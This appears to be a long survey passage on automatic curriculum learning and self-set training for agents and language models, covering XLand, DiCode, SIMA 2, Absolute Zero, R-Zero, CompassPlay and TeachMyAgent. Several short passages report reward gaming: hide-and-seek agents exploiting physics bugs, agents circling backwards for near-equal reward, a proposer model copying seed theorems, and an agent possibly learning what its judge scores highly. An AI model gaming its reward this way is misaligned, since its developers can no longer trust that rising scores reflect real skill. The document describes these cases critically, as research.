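*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) combined varied worlds with varied goals and opponents. In its simulator, XLand, a task consists of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" and "see the opponent", with "and", "or" and "not". This gives more than 10^37 two-player games, and a world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is satisfied.

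Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for any given agent. The training system draws candidates at random, runs the agent and a policy that acts at random for ten episodes each, and accepts a task only if it passes all three of these tests:

- The agent rarely scores high: Pr[R_agent > m_s] < m_solved.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by a margin: Pr[R_agent > R_random + m_>] > m_>cont.
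- The random policy's average return is below a limit, m_cont.

Here R is the return in one episode, and each m is an adjustable threshold. Stooke and colleagues give example settings under which the agent must never score above 450 in its ten episodes, must beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten, and the random policy must average less than 5. Four invented tasks show the effect:

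| Agent's returns over ten episodes | Random policy's average | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 800 | 40 | No, too easy |
| All 0 | 0 | No, too hard |
| 50 to 200 | 1 | Yes |
| 300 in half the episodes, 0 in the rest | 1 | No, too unreliable |

Learnability would give the fourth task the highest possible score if a return of 300 counted as success. XLand can reasonably reject the task because returns in XLand also depend on how quickly the agent satisfied its goal and for how long. An agent that succeeds in every episode may therefore still have much to learn. The rule also tends to reject tasks decided by a coin toss. However, assessing each candidate takes up to 18,000 simulated steps.

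Suitable thresholds change during training, so the system trains a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent is at least as good as another on every chosen performance measure and better on at least one, a copy of the stronger agent with slightly altered thresholds replaces the weaker one. As training went on, the accepted tasks became more competitive and featured stronger opponents, although nobody had programmed the system to favour such tasks.

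Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of unfamiliar test tasks, including every one that people could solve. This is a weak standard, since a single successful step is enough to earn some reward, but the agent's median score was also 112% of the reference score, which came from the best mix of earlier agents. The agent could also play versions of Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek that were not in its training.

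To measure the effect of task selection, the researchers trained new agents from scratch. After 16 billion steps, agents trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of test tasks. Removing task selection lowered that share significantly, as did removing an early-training reward for alternately satisfying and undoing the goal. With both removed, the agent learned nothing useful.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar task over several attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that AdA adapted about as quickly as people did. It trained in an expanded version of XLand, in which objects could combine into new ones. Selecting training tasks by comparing the agent with a policy that does nothing worked better than drawing tasks uniformly, and so did Prioritised Level Replay.

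### Why the right difficulty is not enough

A task can be at the edge of an agent's competence and still be dull. XLand's test worlds contain 12 kinds of object, so the goal "be near one kind while seeing another" has 12 × 11 = 132 versions. If the agent doesn't generalise between them, a difficulty filter may accept them all, and the agent will spend its training on what a person would call the same task. A novelty measure can reject these repeats only if it uses a suitable description of behaviour.

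Zhang, Lehman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model could make this judgement, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting. Their system, OMNI, uses learning progress to find tasks that the agent can learn, then asks the model which of them are worth learning, given what the agent can already do. This worked better than learning progress alone. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also has the model write new tasks as code, including the environment and the reward function. An archive of earlier tasks helps the model propose different ones.

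Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, gets its curriculum by prompting the language model GPT-4 for a suitable next task. The prompt includes what the agent is carrying, where it is, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, and Voyager stores programs that work for later use. GPT-4's weights never change, so the curriculum determines which programs the agent collects. With tasks in random order, Voyager found 93% fewer kinds of item.

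### Dreaming in Code

Tasks that are interesting one at a time do not necessarily lead anywhere. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used generated environments as steps towards one difficult target, the survival game Craftax. (Eurekaverse does something similar with terrain for robots.) Their system, DiCode, works as follows:

1. Pick a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has no offspring on which the agent succeeds in 25% or more of its attempts. Among these, favour levels with high learnability.
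2. Give a language model the parent level's description and the agent's success rates, and ask for a description of a new level.
3. Have the model turn the description into Python code, which can set the map, the agent's equipment, the strength of enemies and the goal.
4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it crashes.
5. Train the agent on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the steps.

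One early level, for example, provided workstations and extra materials for making iron armour. Once the agent could make the armour, the model wrote a version with a harder goal and without that help.

The agent also receives a large bonus for reaching a level's goal. Without this bonus, the agent would collect Craftax's easy rewards, such as those for eating and gathering, and ignore the goal. The language model would then receive a low success rate and might wrongly treat the level as too hard.

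After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 on unfamiliar Craftax worlds, 17% more than the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained with other methods never defeated either.

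The best alternative, with a return of 41.59, was ordinary training with no curriculum. Domain randomisation, Prioritised Level Replay and Sampling For Learnability could choose only among random maps. Choosing a map does not give the agent a sword or weaken an enemy, so these methods had little to work with. The same pattern appears when parts of DiCode are removed or weakened:

| Version | Average return |
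|---|---|
| Full system, 235-billion-parameter language model | 48.55 |
| Parent levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Most of the gain therefore came from adapting the world to the agent's abilities. Picking parents at random lowered the average only slightly, but success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%, so careful selection mattered mainly for the skills learned last. The comparison gave each method the same number of game steps but did not count the cost of running the language model. People wrote the first levels, the prompts and the interface that lets generated code control Craftax.

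### SIMA 2: a model that sets and marks the tasks

Commercial video games do not usually let a training system rewrite their rules or read their internal state. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model trained on gameplay. Two other Gemini models help it improve in an unfamiliar game. One sets a task that should be achievable in the current situation. The other scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the task setter can use the scores to concentrate on weak skills.

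The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's training data. They first used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, to test learning separately from task-setting. At first the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and it scored higher on average than experienced human players. However, the model that awarded these scores also supplied the training signal, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly.

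Progress in the game itself is better evidence. After training with the task setter, the agent could build a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not do. The team also trained the agent in city scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and its scores then improved on most test tasks in natural landscapes.

The agent practised without new human demonstrations, but human input was still extensive. Recordings of people playing other games made up most of its original training data, and people suggested most of the tasks for its first round of reinforcement learning. People also decided what counted as progress. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts, and told the task setter to focus on skills that advance the game. In the final ASKA test, a person gave the agent its instructions.

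### When the generated challenge is a bad one

OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues did the hide-and-seek work, reports that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. Packt Hub lists several cases from the project. Some hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, hiders ran away endlessly with a box, until the designers added a penalty for leaving the area.

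Box riding relied on a similar quirk, but it also led the hiders to develop a new defence. The score can rise whether a discovery is useful or worthless, so someone has to watch recordings of the agents to tell which it is. Running the policy with slightly different physics also helps, because a trick that depends on a precise fault should stop working.

Generated code can also run without errors but describe an impossible level, such as one that requires iron in a world without any. DiCode's check catches only code that crashes, so impossible levels enter training, where they look the same as levels that are too hard. DiCode limits the damage by never using such a level as a parent and by letting the original parent produce another offspring. The agent still wastes some practice, and the language model may make the next level easier when the only problem was the missing iron. Having a program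 or a person complete each level once would prove that it is possible, but this takes a lot of time and effort for long tasks, where generated levels are most useful.

A language-model judge's preferences could restrict the search in a way that is harder to detect. The judge might reject the kind of stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley describe. *Enhanced POET* points out that computers depended on vacuum tubes, which people had invented for unrelated purposes. A judge looking for promising improvements to the abacus might well have rejected them. A model trained on human writing is likely to favour tasks that people already write about, and the record of accepted tasks would not show what it had missed. One precaution is to let a fixed share of tasks bypass the judge, much as ALP-GMM chooses a share of its tracks at random, and to check whether any of them lead to skills that the approved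 tasks did not.

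## Language models that train on problems they set themselves

A language model can practise on generated problems much as a game-playing agent practises on generated levels. The task is a question or a programming exercise, a rollout is one written answer, and the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The systems below train the language model itself, and in most of them a language model also writes the problems. This differs from DiCode and OMNI-EPIC, where a language model sets tasks for a separate agent.

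### Comparing several answers to one problem

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) uses the term "zero-reward barrier" for the case where every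 answer in the group is wrong.

With a success rate of p, the chance that eight answers include both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and 8% at p = 0.01 or 0.99. A model that trains on a fixed set of problems therefore wastes more and more of its answers as it masters the set.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much weight the remaining problems get and removes the theoretical link between learnability and the size of the update. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to replicate the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, worked much better without this division. Another option is to divide by the mean absolute deviation, which gives the advantages in every mixed group the same total size. With the standard deviation, a group with one correct answer in eight gets only two thirds of the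 total that an evenly split group gets.

### Choosing from a fixed set of problems

The simplest remedy is to skip the problems that teach nothing. LILO, the method that Foster and colleagues propose, draws four times as many questions as it needs at each training step and has the model answer each one eight times. It then trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). They tested it on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO and two other algorithms, PPO and VinePPO:

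| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (57,000 mixed problems) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

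The last column compares the number of steps needed to match the best accuracy reached without LILO, but doesn't include the time taken to sample LILO's extra answers. With PPO, these answers raised the time per step from about 220 to 280 seconds, so training that takes 2.5 times fewer steps is roughly twice as fast. VinePPO already samples so many answers that LILO added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

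A fixed set of questions eventually runs out of useful ones. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95%, and Foster and colleagues had to double the number of candidate questions to keep finding learnable ones. Test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. They also applied LILO to a model already trained heavily with reinforcement learning on the same data. Many questions still had high learnability, but training on them barely helped.

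In simulated environments, Sampling For Learnability keeps the same 100 levels for 50 updates. Language models overfitted badly when Foster and colleagues reused a stored batch of questions in this way, so LILO chooses questions again at every step.

### Generating problems at the right level

*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed set of problems with a procedural generator, a program that produces problems and checks the answers. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The generator's settings are how many numbers there are, how large they and the target can be, and which operations are allowed. Each combination of settings is a level, which can supply any number of problems.

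If the model solves a problem s times in n attempts, the regret is

regret = 0 if s = 0, otherwise 1 − s/n

This treats a problem as solvable once the model has solved it at least once. With eight attempts, the scores compare with learnability as follows:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
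| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest for a problem that the model solves just once in eight attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 5% usually gets no correct answers, which makes its regret zero. The average regret for a problem with success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p, which peaks at a success rate of about 26%. A level's regret is the average over its recent problems. If the model has mastered half of them and the other half are impossible, the level's regret is zero, although it would look ideal if judged by its overall success rate of 50%.

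The method combines the buffer of Prioritised Level Replay with the mutations of ACCEL. The buffer starts with levels spread evenly across the range of settings. At each step, random new levels replace a few of those drawn from it. Each mutation changes one setting, and the method mutates levels with a success rate between 5% and 95% most often. The model trains with GRPO on fresh problems from the chosen levels, and its answers also update the regret scores, so scoring takes no extra attempts.

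The largest gain came on DICE, a task in which a 4-billion-parameter model had to calculate the exact probability of an outcome when rolling several dice. After 500 steps, the model reached 71.8% accuracy on levels it had not trained on, compared with 33.3% for the best of six alternatives. The ordinary baselines stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps. On the hard levels, the model reached 72.6%, while those baselines stayed below 5.5%.

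Mutation accounted for most of the difference. Adding random new levels to regret-based selection gave 33.5%, while adding mutation instead gave 62.5%. Mutating levels regardless of their regret gave 47.1%, with large variation between runs.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. After 200 steps, the method led the best alternative by 6.2 points on Countdown, 4.1 on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 3.7 on decimal arithmetic. The method works only where someone has written a problem generator, and the generator fixes the kind of problem in advance.

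### Absolute Zero: writing problems as code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the model write the problems. One language model plays both proposer and solver, somewhat like Alice and Bob in asymmetric self-play. Each problem consists of a Python program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply whichever part is missing. Take a program that adds up the digits of a number:

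| Type of task | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 417 | The output, 12 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 12 | Any input that gives 12, such as 417 or 93 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden inputs |

Training repeats these steps:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.
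2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives a different output the second time.
3. The model tries to solve the accepted problems, and Python checks its answers. In abduction, the proposed input only has to produce the right output.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, the same formula that Faro and colleagues later used as regret.
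5. Training updates the model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, instead of with other answers to the same problem as in GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

They report that their best model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained on human-written problems. Those two models had different starting points, however. Comparing runs that began from the same model gives a more mixed picture:

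| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best comparison trained on human-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero won clearly when it started from the model that specialised in code and lost slightly when it started from the other two. Coming within two points of a run that used 57,000 human-written problems is still a strong result for a system that used none.

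Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system, starting from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 43.3 |
| Without induction | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no earlier problems | 43.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 45.4 |
| Full system | 46.8 |

Rewarding the model for proposing problems of suitable difficulty accounted for 1.4 points of its 7-point gain. Without that reward, it still gained 5.6 points by writing problems on request and training on solving them. Showing the model its earlier problems mattered more than the reward, probably because it made the new ones more varied.

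### Training without an outside check

Python can check whether an output is right, but it can't grade a word problem or a letter of advice. R-Zero, a 2025 system, uses no outside verifier. It starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers each one several times. The system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It keeps questions on which the solver's success rate, measured against that answer, falls within a fixed band, and it penalises the challenger for writing near-duplicates.

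A majority vote is least reliable on the questions that such a curriculum selects. Suppose the solver answers a question nine times, and all its wrong answers are the same. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. At 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time. At 40%, it is right only 27% of the time, so training would usually reinforce the error. Wrong answers are often more scattered than this, which makes the vote more reliable, but a common misconception makes them agree.

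Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, address tasks with no checkable answer at all, such as writing and advice. A proposer writes a request q and a hint h. The other model, the generator, first answers without the hint, and the proposer's reward depends on how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator sees the hint:

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | q, a₍<ₜ₎) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₍<ₜ₎) ]

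Here aₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, T is the number of tokens, and π is the probability that the generator gives a token based on the tokens before it. If a typical token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is 0.22. A request should score near zero if it is easy, because the generator hardly needs the hint, or if the hint is useless. Huang and colleagues subtract penalties for hints longer than about 200 characters and for requests that resemble others in the batch.

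The generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint over the one it wrote without. This training uses only pairs in the lower half of the δ scores, partly because a high δ may mean that the hint revealed the solution. The filter raised the average score only slightly, from 34.65 to 34.96.

A high δ shows that the hint changed the answer, but not whether the change was an improvement, since a misleading hint would also score well. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that the hinted answer is usually better. The gains were modest. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. The Llama model improved at open-ended chat, from 24.1% to 27.9%, while the Qwen model got slightly worse at it and gained mainly in mathematics.

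*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses hints but measures their effect on success. One model writes a whole environment as a Python program, including its rules and reward, together with a hint. The same model then attempts the task with and without the hint, and its reward for designing the environment is the difference in reward between the two conditions. It earns nothing for a misleading hint or an impossible task. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points over eight benchmarks.

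Evidence on R-Zero's side effects is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that it improved Qwen3-8B-Base at mathematics but lowered its strict instruction-following score from 43.1% to 37.6%. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with R-Zero, and the corresponding score rose from 46.4% to 50.5%. The two groups used different training set-ups, and Chu and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, which favours good results. Whether R-Zero damages other skills may therefore depend on the training set-up and how long training runs.

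### How self-set training degrades

Chu and colleagues found that R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked at the second round and then declined. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a similar plateau in a model that trained repeatedly on answers it had labelled itself. The model's average on mathematics tests rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or made it worse. They attribute the plateau to wrong labels building up.

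The problems can also become repetitive in ways that are not obvious. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that such measures can miss a proposer returning in a later round to a type of problem it used before, as well as differently worded problems that require the same reasoning. For instance, a question about a train's journey and one about a filling tank may share few words, but both require multiplying a rate by a time.

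Human-written examples increase the variety of problems that models write. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and used the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct kinds they contained. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12. Prompting with a whole set of human-written examples raised the score to 29. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) likewise adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop, while SPADE provides its designer with documents from a large text collection. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with no such source cannot pose challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors.

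*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the effect of the reward on collapse from the effect of the gate that decides which problems enter training. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward tested, even one that only measured whether the solver agreed with itself. None of these rewards prevented collapse without the gate. Giving the proposer access to correct answers could speed up collapse if the solver was rewarded for self-agreement. Such a solver can earn full reward by settling on one answer, right or wrong, and clean problems helped it do so sooner.

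J-Zero tries to prevent the plateau by also training the judge, the model that scores answers. The judge learns from pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, and in others an answer assembled from solved subproblems should beat one written in a single attempt. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, when its average on tasks with checkable answers had risen from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with R-Zero's best of 49.6.

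The labels were not always right. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of the first round's comparisons, and did not prefer it in more than half until the fourth round. Training the judge also explains less of the lead than it appears to, because a version with a frozen judge reached 52.7. Training mattered more on open-ended tasks, where the final score was 20.8 with the trained judge and 16.4 with the frozen one. Chu and colleagues also started with an existing judge trained on preference data, an outside source of information that R-Zero and G-Zero did not have.

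### Rewarding usefulness instead of difficulty

Even a correct, varied problem of the right difficulty may teach something irrelevant. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for the direction in which a problem would move the solver. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights alters its error on a given solution fastest. If g is the gradient for a new problem and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems, one small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the reference error by about η(g · g_ref). The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

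reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Suppose the solver succeeds half the time on each of two problems, whose cosines are 0.3 and −0.1. A difficulty reward gives both problems 0.5. CompassPlay favours the first, because training on the second is expected to make the solver slightly worse at the reference problems. A problem is eligible only if the solver sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

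The first experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and took the reference gradient from 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw:

| Reward for the proposer | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver trained (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Direction of the gradient | 58.4 | 50.4 |

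Training the proposer with the difficulty reward raised coding scores by about two points compared with leaving it untrained, but did not improve mathematics scores. The gradient reward did better on both, although its mathematics scores varied by several points across three runs. It also takes longer to compute, and a full run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used about 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

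In the second experiment, the models wrote and proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new one. This time the reference gradient came from the seed's proof. The easiest way to match it was to copy the seed, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Many only renamed variables. Lean accepted the proofs because renaming variables doesn't change whether a theorem is true.

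Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words shared by the new theorem and the seed, kept copying below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. This version solved as many target theorems in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 of 3,323 for this version and 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and each method was run only once. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty.

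### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model's score can rise after self-set training without the model gaining a new ability. With GRPO, a model can learn only from problems that it solves at least once in a group of attempts, so each update raises the probability of a kind of answer it could already produce. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts gives a training signal less than 1% of the time. New abilities have to build up through intermediate problems, as in the corridor with twenty choices.

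Several results suggest that much of Absolute Zero's gain came from abilities the starting model already had. The coding version of Qwen gained 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only on programs, which are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics. The average gain also grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. The weaker Llama model gained only 3.2. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 without any self-set problems, almost exactly the score the untuned version reached after Absolute Zero training.

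DICE is better evidence that the choice of problems can extend what a model does. Every method in DICE started from the same model and used the same generator, but only Frontier Learning got far on the hard levels. The untrained model may still have been able to solve some of those problems occasionally. One way to find out is to let it attempt each test problem several hundred times. If it never solves problems that the trained model usually solves, training has probably added an ability, whereas a few correct answers would suggest that training made an existing ability more reliable.

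## Testing an automatic curriculum against a hand-designed one

Researchers usually compare a new automatic curriculum with random tasks or with another algorithm. But most curricula in robotics are still made by hand, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GACL*, so someone training a robot needs a comparison with a hand-designed curriculum. An automatic method is worth adopting if it beats the curriculum an engineer would otherwise have written, or matches it with less work.

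### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose an engineer wants a walking robot to cross a range of obstacle tracks. A fair test has six parts:

1. Choose the test tracks and the pass mark before training starts, and keep them away from whoever designs the curricula.
2. Train the same learner in four ways: only on the target tracks, on random tracks, with a hand-designed curriculum, and with the automatic method.
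3. Tune all of them equally hard, including the hand-designed curriculum.
4. Give each the same total number of steps, and count the rollouts that go into scoring tasks.
5. Repeat every condition with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance events), and report the failed runs too.
6. List everything that people had to tell each method about the tasks.

Training only on the target shows whether the agent needs a curriculum. Training on random tracks shows how much of the gain comes from variety alone. The hand-designed curriculum is the easiest baseline to get wrong, because a careless one makes any algorithm look good. Much of ALP-GMM's lead over its Oracle baseline, for example, came from Oracle never returning to easy tracks, and POET's direct-path baseline was given only as many training steps as a single line of ancestors.

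Counting costs is harder for a manual curriculum, since most of them arise before the final run. Say that an automatic teacher needs 10 million steps for training and 6 million for scoring. A person's schedule needs only 10 million, but finding it took five trial runs of 10 million steps each. For a single robot, the totals are 16 million and 60 million. If the same schedule works for many robots, the cost of the trial runs spreads out, and from the ninth robot on, the manual curriculum is cheaper per robot. (This leaves out the engineer's time.)

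Most experiments use too few seeds. In *TeachMyAgent*, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) ran ALP-GMM in two conditions that differed only in information it does not use. Averaged over 32 runs per condition, it mastered 52.1% of the test tracks in one and 47.1% in the other. Single runs in the second condition had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so an average of three runs would have a standard error of 8 points, compared with 2.5 for 32 runs.

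The choice of test tasks can also determine the result. Romac and colleagues tested one method that steers training towards a bell-shaped spread of target tasks, but their test tasks covered the whole range evenly. The method did worse than training on random tasks in 11 of 15 experiments, and they attribute this to the mismatch. Average success can also hide weaknesses, which is why it helps to test each agent on the levels where it does worst.

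### Adding numbers and crossing mazes

One experiment in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) included all three baselines. The teacher favours tasks where the student's scores are changing fastest, whether they are rising or falling.

In the first experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits from worked examples, and the score was the number of training steps it needed to reach 99% accuracy. In the one-dimensional version, each task set the maximum length of both numbers, so the natural order runs from one digit to nine. Other researchers had already published a carefully tuned manual curriculum for this problem. The versions of the teacher that used the absolute rate of change beat both that curriculum and a uniform mix of tasks.

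In the two-dimensional version, each task set the lengths of the two numbers separately, which gives 81 combinations with no obvious order. The manual curriculum, which raised both lengths together, was hard to beat, and the uniform mix was competitive, even though the lack of an obvious order might be expected to give an algorithm a bigger advantage. Matiisen and colleagues observed that the network learned this version faster, so a teacher had less time to save.

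They tried four algorithms with several settings, and different ones performed best in the two versions. Comparing the best of many teachers with one manual curriculum favours the teachers, because a user would not know beforehand which to pick. The algorithm that picks tasks by sampling from their recent score changes was competitive in both versions and had the fewest settings to tune.

The Minecraft experiment used mazes of up to four rooms, separated by walls with a doorway or by lava with a bridge. The agent gained 1,000 points for touching the target and lost 1,000 for dying or running out of time. The manual curriculum moved through five kinds of maze on a fixed schedule of 2 million steps. An agent trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, and one trained on a uniform mix improved slowly. The automatic teacher did about as well as the manual schedule.

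Each of these results is based on three seeds. The Minecraft results also exclude some failed runs. The first maze was a single room, where agents learned to circle backwards because this earned almost as much reward as looking for the target. Matiisen and colleagues added a penalty for moving backwards, which fixed most runs, and discarded some of those that still failed. The published curves therefore show how well the methods perform when they work, without showing how often they fail. They could look identical even if one curriculum failed in a quarter of its runs and another in none.

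### Seven teachers and the knowledge they need

TeachMyAgent measures how much each automatic teacher depends on a person's knowledge of the tasks, though its baselines don't include a hand-designed curriculum. Romac and colleagues tuned seven teachers, trying about 70 settings for each, and compared them with choosing tasks at random. The students were simulated walkers on the stump tracks used to test ALP-GMM. They trained for 20 million steps and then attempted 100 test tracks.

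Five variants of the environment tested different challenges in teaching. In one, the stumps could be so tall that almost 80% of the tracks were impossible. In another, the researchers cut up the range of settings and shuffled the pieces, so that settings for possible and impossible tracks were next to each other. They also varied how much expert knowledge a teacher received. A teacher with little knowledge was given only the pass mark, while one with full knowledge was also told where the easy tracks were.

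The table shows the percentage of test tracks mastered, first when teachers were given little knowledge and then when they were given full knowledge. The last column is for Parkour, a harder environment where teachers were given only the pass mark.

| Teacher | Knowledge it requires | Mostly impossible tracks | Shuffled tracks | Parkour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | None | 18.0 | 30.3 | 16.9 |
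| ALP-GMM | None | 43.5 / 48.4 | 44.2 / 42.5 | 26.4 |
| Covar-GMM | None | 31.2 / 38.2 | 34.3 / 41.3 | 22.1 |
| RIAC | None | 20.5 / 25.2 | 38.3 / 37.7 | 23.0 |
| Goal GAN | Pass mark | 12.7 / 39.7 | 34.7 / 41.2 | 20.3 |
| Setter-Solver | Pass mark | 25.3 / 28.2 | 31.6 / 34.7 | 11.3 |
| Automatic domain randomisation | Pass mark, easy starting task | 7.8 / 45.3 | 17.0 / 17.0 | 6.7 |
| Self-paced learning | Starting and target tasks | 6.7 / 19.1 | 18.1 / 31.0 | 13.5 |

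ALP-GMM did nearly as well without expert knowledge as the best of the other methods did with it. (RIAC uses no expert knowledge, so the gap between its two figures for mostly impossible tracks is due to chance.) Goal GAN did poorly when the researchers erased everything the student had learned, which they did twice per run. When Goal GAN had little expert knowledge, its student mastered 9.3% of the tracks, compared with 27.8% for a student given random tasks. Its generator kept proposing goals that had suited the student before the reset.

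Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) depended most on information supplied by people. ADR starts from a single task and widens the range of each setting separately. If the student does well at the edge of the current range, the range grows by one step, and if it does badly, the range shrinks. When ADR started from an easy track, it more than doubled the score achieved with random tasks on the mostly impossible tracks. When it started at a random point, it often began among tracks that the student could not cross, so the range never grew. ADR failed on shuffled tracks even with full knowledge, because it treats everything beyond a hard edge as at least as hard.

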